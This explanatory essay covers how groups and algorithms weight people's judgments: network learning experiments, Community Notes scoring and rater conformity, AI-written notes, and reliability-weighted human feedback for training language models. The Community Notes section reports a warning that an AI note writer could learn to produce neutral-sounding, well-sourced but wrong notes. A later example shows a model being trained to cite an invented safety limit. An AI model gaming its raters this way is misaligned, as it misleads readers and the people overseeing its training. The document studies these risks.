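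One-sixth would be an equal share in a single panel of five people plus an expert, but an equal share in a network of 5,001 people would be 0.02%. No panel gives the expert more attention than it gives any colleague, so nothing looks wrong from inside a panel.

Suppose each person's first estimate is typically off by 20. A panel of five that talks only among itself would typically be off by 8.9. If the shared expert listens to every panel, the whole network would be off by about 3.3, because she also passes information from one panel to another. But nobody can listen to 5,000 people. If the expert ignores them all, every panel eventually adopts her first estimate and is typically off by 20, which is worse than if it had never consulted her. Her first estimate would have to be typically off by less than 8.9 for the panels to benefit from following her this closely.

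For yes-or-no questions, the danger is that all the panels fail together. If the 1,000 panels face the same question and each is independently right 77% of the time, about 230 will be wrong. If they all instead follow an expert who is right 85% of the time, the average number of wrong panels falls to 150, but on any given question either none is wrong or all 1,000 are.

In the DeGroot model, people's weights never change, even if the leader keeps making mistakes. Everyone also starts with an estimate, which isn't true of Lena. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that when some people start without an estimate, the outcome may reflect only some of the available information, even in a network that would otherwise have found the truth.

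Concentrated influence isn't always harmful, either. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of concentrated influence depends on how the first estimates are spread. According to a later paper by several of the same researchers, such influence can help when a few estimates are wildly high, since these distort an average.

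### Groups that learned whom to follow

Some groups do get better as influence becomes concentrated. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) put people in groups of 12 and had them estimate the strength of the correlation in 20 scatter plots. In each round, everyone in a group saw a plot with the same true correlation, but some people's plots were much clearer than others', and nobody knew whose. After ten rounds, the researchers reshuffled who got the clear plots.

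In each round, participants first made a guess. Those in networks then saw the guesses of up to three others and could revise their own. The first experiment, with 719 people, compared fixed networks with networks in which participants could change whom they followed after each round. Everybody saw the scores. In the second experiment, with 702 people, everyone in a network could change whom they followed, but some saw everyone's scores, some saw only their own and some saw none.

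The table gives the reduction in error. The "adapted" columns cover rounds 6 to 10 and 16 to 20, after people had time to learn whom to follow.

| Comparison | Individuals, all rounds | Group average, all rounds | Individuals, adapted | Group average, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to switch, compared with a fixed network | 17% | 18% | 36% | 40% |
| Everyone's scores, compared with own score only | 20% | 16% | 32% | 29% |
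| Own score only, compared with no scores | 7% | 11% | 21% | 29% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the 7% and the 11%. An earlier version of the study, *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018), reports that in the adapted rounds, the average of a whole group that could switch had 21% less error than the best of the people who worked alone.

The networks did this by becoming more centralised, as people increasingly followed those with good scores. When the reshuffle made the old scores misleading, the networks became slightly less centralised before people settled on new leaders. Participants also tended to keep their own guess when it was accurate and revise it when it wasn't, which helped even those who saw no scores.

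Anna would have recovered in these groups. All 12 people answered every question, so someone with no followers still built up a record that everyone could see. People also saw the correct answer after every round, and it didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Since they guessed privately first, they didn't need to agree with the leader to protect a score.

Accurate feedback matters as much as the freedom to switch. When Almaatouq and colleagues added noise to the scores in a simulation, the networks' advantage shrank until they did no better than a plain average of independent guesses. A short track record, like the water panel's after five meetings, is also a noisy score.

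Groups can also react to scores too quickly. In a different simulation, *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks* found that the stricter people were about dropping those they consulted, the worse their group performed in the long run. Simulations by Almaatouq's team suggest that switching quickly works better when the best judges change often, but that switching more slowly eventually gives lower errors when they don't.

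The experiments didn't test the case closest to many real systems, where people learn only about those they already follow. Participants saw everyone's scores, only their own, or none. A workplace tool might record how well a recommended colleague's advice turned out, but not what the others would have advised. Its feedback would be accurate, but it could still keep Anna from being recommended.

### When software chooses whom people hear

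Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran the closest direct test of an algorithm that steers influence within human groups, reported in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*. They divided 704 people into 44 networks of 16. Participants in each network predicted ten events due within weeks, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on a certain date. They gave a probability and a short reason, then saw some of the others' answers and revised their own four times.

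In a quarter of the networks, people heard from the same others throughout each question. In the rest, one of three algorithms changed the connections between revisions:

- One found the most extreme forecast on the side the group was leaning towards, and showed it to the three people furthest on the other side.
- Another stopped the two most extreme people from seeing anyone else's forecast, and showed each of theirs to two people in the middle.
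- The last paired people off so that nobody met the same person twice.

In the preregistered comparison, none of the algorithms made the groups' final forecasts significantly more accurate. When the researchers instead looked at how much each group improved through discussion, the algorithm that protected extreme views did better than the fixed network. But this result was only just significant (p = 0.044), and it disappeared with absolute instead of squared errors.

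The participants may have had little knowledge to share. The groups leaned towards the correct outcome 52% of the time. Groups with fixed connections had an average squared error of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" every time. The algorithms also chose people by what they forecast rather than how accurate they had been, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that recommend experts.

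People may not notice when such a system misleads them. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 participants in which algorithms ranked short posts on political and social topics. Participants often found high-engagement posts interesting and insightful, but those posts were more likely to leave them with less accurate beliefs. An algorithm that favoured posts likely to improve accuracy helped on some topics, particularly those with an objective answer. If the same pattern holds for experts, asking users whether a recommended person was helpful will produce a high but unreliable score.

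Two other recent experiments used language models to run the discussion without telling anyone whom to believe. In both, each member had some facts that the others lacked, so the group had to pool them to find the best option. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that chose a city for a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator shared more information, mainly because the least active members participated more. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate. Groups in which a model wrote to everyone together revealed more facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator. When the model wrote to each person privately, members spent less time repeating what everyone already knew.

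A facilitator like this could get Marta to explain why she thinks the water is unsafe without first identifying her as the best judge. It also gives people who rarely speak a chance to build a track record. But it can't help the group decide how much weight to give her view if the others remain unconvinced.

Pappu and colleagues did name the expert, but their teams consisted of language models, and the researchers picked the expert themselves instead of having a system learn who it was. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI repeatedly tells human groups which member to follow and learns from the results. In such an experiment, some groups could use a system that scores only the people it recommends, while others use one that scores everybody or sometimes picks at random. To show how often a lucky start decides who leads, the experiment would need many parallel groups with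 equally able members, as Music Lab had parallel worlds with identical songs.

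## Community Notes, where an algorithm decides which raters count

Community Notes is the best-documented case of software setting people's standing, which may in turn change what they say. X publishes the code and every rating, so outsiders can recompute the scores. Twitter, as X was then called, launched the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021 and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note publicly once enough people with different points of view have rated it helpful.

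With no ground truth to check against, the notes' scores and the raters' standing both come from the same ratings.

### How a note gets its score

The algorithm turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one like this:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is how readily a person rates notes "Helpful" compared with other raters. Viewpoints are positions on a single scale that nobody defines in advance. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, so two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up at opposite ends of the scale. In practice the scale runs roughly from the political left to the political right. Like the Dawid-Skene model, this algorithm estimates people and items together, but it also allows for people favouring their own side.

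Only a note's helpfulness score counts as a sign of quality. The main conditions for publication are a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

Suppose the overall mean is 0.4, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1. Two notes each receive ten ratings of Helpful and two of Not Helpful:

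| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −1 | 10 Helpful | 5 Helpful, 1 Not Helpful |
| Raters at +1 | 2 Not Helpful | 5 Helpful, 1 Not Helpful |
| Average rating | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.43 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at −1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for raters at +1, which matches their actual ratings. Note A's support comes from one side, so the viewpoint term accounts for nearly all of it. Viewpoint can't explain Note B's support, so that support counts as helpfulness, whereas a plain vote would treat the two notes alike.

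The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that this works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings showing no helpfulness at all:

helpfulness = average leftover × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the leftover is a rating minus the mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. Note B has an average leftover of 0.43, but its score is only 0.25 because it has just twelve ratings. It would need about 108 ratings in the same proportions to reach 0.40, whereas a note that everyone found helpful would need 18.

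Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met all the main model's other conditions, and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. X publishes about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

Raters with different viewpoints can agree on a note that is wrong, and the method cannot detect a mistake that both sides share. Laprevotte cites an encouraging study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but good sources are easy to find on that subject.

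### How raters gain and lose standing

In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes only once it reached five. The score goes up when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. It goes down when the rating is the opposite of that status, according to X's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today. This is consensus-based scoring, but the algorithm determines the consensus rather than a simple majority.

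Note writers have a separate score, Writing Impact, which rises when their notes reach Helpful status and falls when their notes end up Not Helpful. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that writers lose the ability to submit notes if at least three of their last five were Not Helpful. The researchers took this rule from X's guide as it stood in August 2025, when new contributors still had to earn the ability to write notes.

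BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that the company later extended the requirement to existing contributors, saying it had greatly improved the average note. Those who had already reached a Rating Impact of five or a Writing Impact of one could still write notes.

A further score, called rater helpfulness, helps determine whose ratings count. A 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor scores* describes two rounds of scoring. The second round includes a person's ratings only if they have rated at least ten notes and have a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. X says this is meant to give more weight to people who are good at identifying what others with different viewpoints will find helpful, and to make manipulation harder. X revises the algorithm often, so the threshold may have changed.

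An author's standing also affects how many ratings a note gets. Community Notes' documentation from 2024 lists the author's Writing Impact and success rate among the criteria for choosing which notes to show raters, so a note from an established author can collect ratings faster. Because the penalty on a note's score shrinks as ratings accumulate, a good note from that author reaches 0.40 sooner than an equally good one from a newcomer. Its success then raises the author's Writing Impact, while the newcomer has less chance to build a record. Of the older notes that Laprevotte found were waiting only for more ratings, 44% received no ratings after their first day from raters who had earned the ability to write notes.

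### Why conformity would matter

Rating Impact gives people a reason to guess how a note will turn out instead of saying what they think of it. Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater who does some of each:

report = w × own view + (1 − w) × expected result

The weight w is 1 for a rater who reports honestly and gets smaller the more a rater worries about their score. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that raters lean more towards the expected result on controversial notes.

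Suppose the two people who rated Note A unhelpful expect it to be published. If w is 0.5, each reports a rating halfway between 0 and 1, which is Somewhat Helpful. The note's average rating rises only from 0.83 to 0.92, but its helpfulness rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The algorithm gives a few dissenters a lot of influence because agreement across viewpoints depends on them, so its results are distorted more than a plain vote's would be when they stop dissenting.

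Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if everyone reports honestly, the estimates of helpfulness approach the true values as the numbers of users and notes grow. If people conform, at least some estimates stay wrong no matter how much data there is. The model also places people who lean slightly towards the minority on the majority's side, so its output understates how much people disagreed.

### What happened after September 2022

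To see whether raters did conform, Alimohammadi and colleagues analysed public data from June 2022 to May 2023. The data don't include past viewpoint scores, so the researchers reran X's code for each week on all the ratings up to that point. They treated 1 October 2022 as the date the new rule took effect.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the scale | 41.6% | 36.2% |
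| Minority raters' average distance from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The viewpoint match is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's. Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change, its correlation with ratings fell by a third, so a note's side became a poorer guide to how they would rate it. This is what one would expect if they had started to rate against their own side to match the result.

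Minority raters also seemed to avoid controversial topics such as national politics and war, where their disagreement would be most useful. The share of their ratings that went to notes on these topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, although they didn't rate fewer notes overall.

### Other explanations

These changes fit the conformity account, but much else changed at the same time. In its September announcement, Twitter also promised to admit contributors faster and show notes to more people. Elon Musk bought the company in late October, and the United States held midterm elections in November. No comparable group of raters was unaffected, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Rating Impact from the effects of the other changes.

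Alimohammadi and colleagues partly account for the arrival of new people by tracking two groups separately. Among people who were already active before October, the share on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% by January. Among people who joined between October and January, the share barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.5%. Because the newcomers were about evenly split, their arrival should have raised the overall minority share, so their own views don't explain why it fell.

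The comparison also poses a problem for the conformity explanation. In September, the requirement to earn a score before writing applied to newcomers, but the established raters were the ones who shifted. Conformity might still explain this, because newcomers may have conformed from their first day, leaving no change to observe, and established writers could already lose the ability to write by producing unhelpful notes. But established raters had less to gain than newcomers from a higher Rating Impact. The shift was also smaller with a later version of X's code, at 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

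The algorithm estimates everyone's viewpoint score from all the ratings together, so a wave of new raters and notes can shift an established rater's score even if that rater hasn't changed.

The fall in the correlation may partly reflect a change in what people were rating. Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted notes by topic in three ways. With both methods that used language models, the share of ratings on controversial topics fell by more than 20 percentage points. A rater's viewpoint presumably matters less for a note about a hurricane than for one about an election, so the correlation could have fallen even if everyone had kept rating honestly.

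The publication results also have another possible explanation. Notes on both kinds of topic did better because X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at around the same time. That change helps notes that had fallen just short of the old definition, and notes on uncontroversial topics may have been more likely to be in that group. The topic labels are also rough. The main classifier left 64% of notes without a topic, and it agreed with each of the language-model methods on only about 11% of the notes that both had labelled. All three methods did point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

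The rise in prediction error is probably the weakest evidence that raters conformed. If raters were converging on an expected result, their ratings should arguably have become easier to predict. New raters with short records would also make prediction harder, even if no one conformed.

Statistical tests show that most of these shifts are unlikely to be chance, but they don't identify the cause. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the topic comparisons descriptive. Raters do have an incentive to conform, and some very likely responded to it, but the data don't show how many did or how much of the change they caused. X could find out by hiding the score from a random half of new raters, or by randomly assigning raters different thresholds for writing notes.

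### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to stop rewarding agreement with the final result. Their method first fits X's model as usual. It then computes each rater's residuals, which are the differences between the ratings they gave and the ratings the model predicted for them. Finally, it fits the model again, giving each rater this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (variance of the rater's residuals)

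The idea comes from a standard result in statistics that weighting unbiased measurements this way gives the most precise average when some are noisier than others. Someone who consistently rates from a minority viewpoint keeps their influence because the model already predicts their disagreement with the majority.

In a test on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method predicted the following week's ratings with 5.7% lower average error and 28% lower median error than the basic model. But predicting ratings better does not necessarily make a model better at identifying good notes. The proof that the weights are optimal assumes that everyone reports honestly, and Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the new rule would make people do so.

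Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue that this kind of weighting favours the wrong people. A partisan who always votes for one side is very predictable, and so is somebody who rates every note Helpful, but neither gives the group any information about whether a particular note is good.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, and two people rate four notes on which viewpoint plays no part:

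| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated helpfulness | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Careful rater | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater who always says "Helpful" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The careful rater has a leniency of zero, so the model predicts 0.7 for the first two notes and 0.3 for the others. Her residuals are 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.3, with a variance of 0.065 and a weight of about 15. The other rater has a leniency of 0.5, so the model predicts 1.2 for the first two notes and 0.8 for the others. His residuals are all 0.2 in size, with a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 25. His ratings count for more than hers, although they carry no information about the notes.

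Goyal and colleagues examined real ratings from the six months before the 2024 presidential election and found that weights of this kind were much higher for raters with more extreme viewpoints. Moderate raters, and those whose politics don't fit on one scale, looked unreliable because the model predicted their ratings badly.

### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

Goyal and colleagues add one number for each rater, called quality sensitivity:

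rating = overall mean + leniency + (rater's sensitivity × note's helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's model is the case where everyone has a sensitivity of 1. The new method estimates it from the leftovers, meaning what remains of each rating after subtracting the mean, leniency and viewpoint terms:

sensitivity = (sum of leftover × helpfulness + c) ÷ (sum of helpfulness² + c)

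The sums run over the notes a person has rated, and a negative result becomes zero. The constant c pulls the estimate towards 1 when there is little evidence. Without it, the careful rater in the example would have a sensitivity of 0.2 ÷ 0.16, or 1.25, and the person who always says "Helpful" would have zero, because his leniency explains all his ratings and his leftovers are zero.

With the constant that Goyal and colleagues used, about 2.2, he would lose influence slowly. His sensitivity would still be 0.93 after four such notes and would fall to one-half only after about 55. This protects newcomers from losing influence over a few odd ratings, but it also gives nearly full influence to each of a manipulator's new accounts.

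The team fitted the model to 45 million ratings by 412,381 people. Most people's influence barely changed, since the median sensitivity was 1.01 and only 1% of raters fell below 0.48. To check that sensitivity is stable, the team split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated it from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how extreme a person's viewpoint was.

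The new model also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the basic model's accuracy. This could matter a lot, because Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, while those attached after 48 hours cut them by less than 10%. But Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones. They acknowledge that a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well on this test.

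They therefore ran simulations in which they knew every note's true quality. With 30% bad raters, the method reduced the error from 0.194 to 0.143. But the simulated raters suited the method, since good ones had a sensitivity of exactly 1 and bad ones exactly 0. In another test, they added coordinated attacks on good notes to the real data. The attacked notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than under the basic model, so the method weakened the attacks but didn't stop them. An attacker could also build up a high sensitivity by rating honestly, then use it against a few targets.

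Quality sensitivity seems the better of the two remedies because it doesn't reward people for being predictable, but both still depend on consensus. Suppose Marta rates notes about drinking water and notices errors that people on the left and right both miss. The model can't explain her dissent by her viewpoint, so her residuals grow and the first method gives her less weight. Her ratings also don't track the estimated helpfulness, so the second method gives her a lower sensitivity. Goyal and colleagues reply that an expert like her will regain influence once later ratings prove her right. That requires other raters to learn what she knew, and a note about a forgotten post may never get those ratings.

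Raters would also still have a motive to conform, because those who wanted a high sensitivity would do well to guess what both sides will find helpful. Both teams compared their methods with X's basic model, without the second round that excludes raters who score poorly, so the gains over the full system could be smaller.

### AI systems that write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include members of X's Community Notes team, proposes letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. It also proposes using the ratings to train the models, which the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback.

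Developers would train the AI writer on human feedback in the usual way, except that the reward model would predict how several kinds of rater would rate a draft note. They would put those predictions into the Community Notes formula to calculate the note's expected helpfulness, which would be the reward. The writer would therefore gain little from pleasing only one side, however large it was.

Li and colleagues warn that, because raters can't check everything, a model might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It might also settle on one bland style that offends nobody, or produce so many notes that raters can't keep up. They suggest rewarding some variety in style and research, and giving raters AI tools that argue for and against a note.

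The writing part of the proposal is now in use. X's developer documentation describes an interface through which approved AI writers can find eligible posts and submit notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used it to test their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. The program searched the web and X, then wrote a note if it judged that there was enough evidence. It published 1,614 notes, each labeled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

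A smaller share of the AI's notes reached Helpful status (13.1%, compared with 18.0% of the human notes), but the comparison was unfair. The AI's notes tended to arrive later because it could respond only after enough users had flagged a post. They had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, so the algorithm's penalty held them back more.

On a scale from 0 to 1, individual raters who were neutral or left-leaning scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated helpfulness using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. However, the difference in how many would have been published could have been due to chance.

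These results show that people liked the AI's notes, but not that the notes were more accurate. On posts with both kinds of note, the human one usually came first, so some raters may have learned from it before they judged the AI's. But if the advantage is real, AI writers could save raters a lot of time. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers seven months of data, found that each successful AI note took 304 ratings, while each successful human note took 908.

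### Notes that high-scoring writers can trigger

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let people with high enough scores choose posts for an AI to write about. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. When someone with a Writing Impact of at least 10 flags a post, X's language model Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. After at least five ratings, the usual formula scores the draft, and the system can then write a new version that takes the suggestions into account. The system replaces a draft more readily if raters have found it unhelpful.

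De and colleagues studied all 19,146 note versions written up to early May 2026, on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, but rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note. Notes generally became more helpful as people revised them, especially after suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. Experienced contributors did most of this work.

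Collaborative notes reached Helpful status less often than notes by humans or AI writers alone, largely because too few people rated them. They mostly covered posts that had no other notes, so they may still have been useful. The threshold of 10 gives successful writers extra power over which posts Grok addresses, but it doesn't let them decide whether its notes appear.

### From a rater's score to a training signal

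A contributor's standing could therefore end up influencing how an AI system is trained. X already uses most of the steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| People whose ratings match notes' final status gain Rating Impact and can write notes | In use |
| People with a low rater helpfulness score don't count in the second round of scoring | In use, according to documentation from 2024 |
| Writers with a Writing Impact of at least 10 can trigger a draft by Grok | In use since February 2026 |
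| Human ratings determine whether AI-written notes appear | In use |
| Ratings and suggestions lead Grok to rewrite a draft | In use since February 2026 |
| A reward model learns from the ratings and trains an AI writer | Proposed in 2025 |

Unlike rewriting a single draft, training the model would change how it writes every later note. Neither Li and Bakker's evaluation nor the study of collaborative notes tested this training.

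If raters do conform, training would treat their guesses as opinions. A reward model trained on ratings like the softened ones for Note A would overestimate how much the other side likes one-sided notes, and the AI writer would be rewarded for producing more of them.

The developers would also have to choose whose ratings to learn from. X publishes the full history of ratings, so the developers could include raters whom the second round of scoring leaves out. Excluding them would remove some careless and dishonest raters, but also anyone who lost standing by being right before other raters agreed.

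## Choosing which people train and check an AI

Developers who train a language model on human judgments have to decide whom to ask and how much each person's answer should count. Many have instead treated all their raters as one person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three influential projects did this even though raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

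### A reliability number for each rater

Work on this problem usually starts from a formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here e is about 2.718, the values are what the two answers are really worth, and β (beta) is the rater's reliability. A rater with a β of zero chooses at random. Suppose A is better by one unit, Marta's β is 2, and Lena's is 0.2. Marta then prefers A 88% of the time, and Lena prefers it 55% of the time. The log-odds of choosing correctly equal β times the difference in value, so under the log-odds rule Marta's choice counts ten times as much as Lena's.

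A single β per person is crude, since Marta may judge microbiology well and press releases badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews newer methods that let β vary with the kind of question, including one that chooses the question and the rater together.

The more serious limit is that β can't fall below zero in the version Freedman and colleagues use, so the formula allows for careless raters but not for raters who reliably prefer the worse answer. If most raters fall for the same confidently stated mistake, a system that relies on this formula will treat their agreement as strong evidence that the mistaken answer is better.

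### Paying to ask the right person

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested whether a learning program does better when it can choose its teacher. They simulated four teachers, each of whom judged one part of a task well, and used their comparisons to train programs to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. The average final scores were 396 for balancing and 259 for walking when a random teacher judged each comparison, and 756 and 890 when the teacher most reliable for that comparison did. Each average covers only five runs, and the balancing scores varied widely. The researchers also told the program which teacher was most reliable each time, which they concede wouldn't be feasible with real people.

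Freedman and colleagues then added prices, and let the system decide when to ask as well as whom. Their method, active teacher selection, works like this:

1. The system starts with probabilities for how valuable each kind of item is and for what each of its possible actions will produce.
2. It simulates possible futures and decides whether to act now or pay a particular teacher to compare two items.
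3. If it asks, it uses the preference formula, with that teacher's β, to update its beliefs about the items' values. If it acts, it sees what the action produced but not how valuable the result was.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, and keeps asking only while an answer seems worth its price.

In the main experiment, a simulated system recommended one of three conferences to a student without knowing which types of paper the student would find relevant. Instead of making a recommendation, it could consult one of three professors. One answered at random (β = 0), one nearly at random (β = 0.01), and one was almost never wrong (β = 50). The researchers ran 20 versions of the task 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run.

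Active teacher selection earned the highest total reward. Systems that explored on a fixed schedule of 100 or 200 steps found the best conference about as often, but earned less reward in the process. A system that chose when to ask, but was assigned a random professor, recommended all three conferences about equally often.

However, the set-up favoured the method. The fixed-schedule systems always asked the second professor, who picks the better of the two most different paper types only 52% of the time. A random draw also picks a nearly useless professor two times in three. Real raters probably differ less than these professors do, so choosing between them should matter less.

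A system that needs to know how much better one answer is than another shouldn't always ask its most reliable rater, because a noisier rater can provide more information. The third professor would prefer the better paper type every time, whether it was slightly better or much better, so those answers don't show the size of the difference. The information one comparison gives about that size is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of preferring the better item. If the difference is one unit, this is greatest for a rater who is right about 92% of the time.

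The system also had every professor's β in advance. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it separately, by giving everyone the same comparison and counting how often each person picks the better item, but this requires someone to know which item is better. They also warn that a system could consult some groups too rarely if its estimates of reliability were biased, for example by seniority or cultural background.

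### Reliability-weighted training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable raters are without known answers, then use those estimates in training language models. In their data, several people judge each pair of answers, voting for one, the other or a tie. From these votes, the Dawid-Skene method estimates each rater's error rates and the probable right verdict on each pair. The researchers discard pairs that are probably ties and give the others more influence on training if reliable raters agree. A pair on which five equally reliable raters are unanimous counts about 1.7 times as much as one on which they split three to two.

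The table shows results for Llama 3, a small open model, trained on 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The score is how often the model's answer to a hard request beat GPT-4's.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.9% |
| Plain combined votes, with all pairs equal | 43.7% |
| The same, without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights without reliability estimates | 42.5% |
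| Reliability estimates without agreement weights | 45.4% |
| Both | 46.6% |

The full method did best, but dropping the pairs that raters were unsure about produced about half of its gain over plain combined votes. The reliability estimates may help partly in the same way, because they raised the share of pairs that are dropped as ties from 12% to 29%.

Reliability weighting gave a higher score in 32 of 36 comparisons, which covered two collections of ratings, two models, three training methods and three measures. Fifteen of these gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from one training method that had done very badly on one collection with ordinary labels. A language model picks the winner in these benchmarks, so the results measure another model's approval rather than accuracy.

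One of the two collections did not include the raters' identities, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who appeared first in the list of ratings as one person, everyone who appeared second as another, and so on. Scores improved on this collection too, which makes it harder to credit the gains to recognising reliable individuals. In the other collection, most people with very low reliability scores had rated few items, so a newcomer could easily look like a bad rater.

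### Ten raters and a shared blind spot

Suppose ten people check a model's answers to questions about water treatment and mark each one as sound or flawed. All ten judge four-fifths of the answers correctly. The remaining fifth cite a safety limit that doesn't exist. Three raters look up the limit and mark those answers as flawed, while the other seven mark them as sound without looking it up.

The next table shows two scores for each person and the log-odds weights calculated from them. Accuracy is capped at 99% to keep the weights finite.

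| Basis for the weights | Score and weight of each of the seven | Score and weight of each of the three | The three's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Agreement with the majority | 99%, 4.60 | 80%, 1.39 | 11% |
| Ground truth | 80%, 1.39 | 99%, 4.60 | 59% |

Scoring by agreement (second row) gives the only three people who noticed the problem a combined weight of 4.2 out of 36.3, which cuts their influence by more than half. Scoring by ground truth (third row) gives them 13.8 out of 23.5, enough to outvote the other seven.

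Agreement scoring also makes the system far too confident. Its weights give odds of over a trillion to one in favor of a flawed answer being sound, while the ground-truth weights give odds of about 60 to 1 that the answer is flawed. Both figures assume that raters err independently, which these seven clearly don't.

The votes alone could not correct this, because the ten people would vote exactly the same way if the limit were real and the three kept raising the same false alarm. In that case, agreement scoring would be right to discount the three. Someone has to look up the limit to find out which case it is.

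To see what the weights do to a model, suppose it can either cite the invented limit or leave it out, and at first does each half the time. Seven raters prefer the version with the limit and three prefer the version without it. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the reward model reproduces the raters' weighted preferences, the formula that Liu and colleagues give for the result becomes:

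odds of citing the limit = starting odds × (weight in favour ÷ weight against)^strength

Strength is higher when the penalty is smaller.

| Weights | Cites the invented limit, strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | 84% | over 99% |
| From agreement | 89% | 98% | over 99% |
| From ground truth | 41% | 33% | 3% |

Equal weights also train the model to invent limits, so agreement scoring isn't the original cause. Agreement scoring makes the model learn the habit faster and hides more of the disagreement that might have warned the developers. Of the three rules, only the one that uses ground truth trains the model to stop inventing limits.

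Reliability weighting works well without such blind spots, so how common they are matters a great deal. In simulations from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), weights learned from the votes alone beat a plain majority when judges differed in quality and erred independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated a group in which two of twelve annotators were adversarial. With seven labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 97% of the true labels and majority vote 91%.

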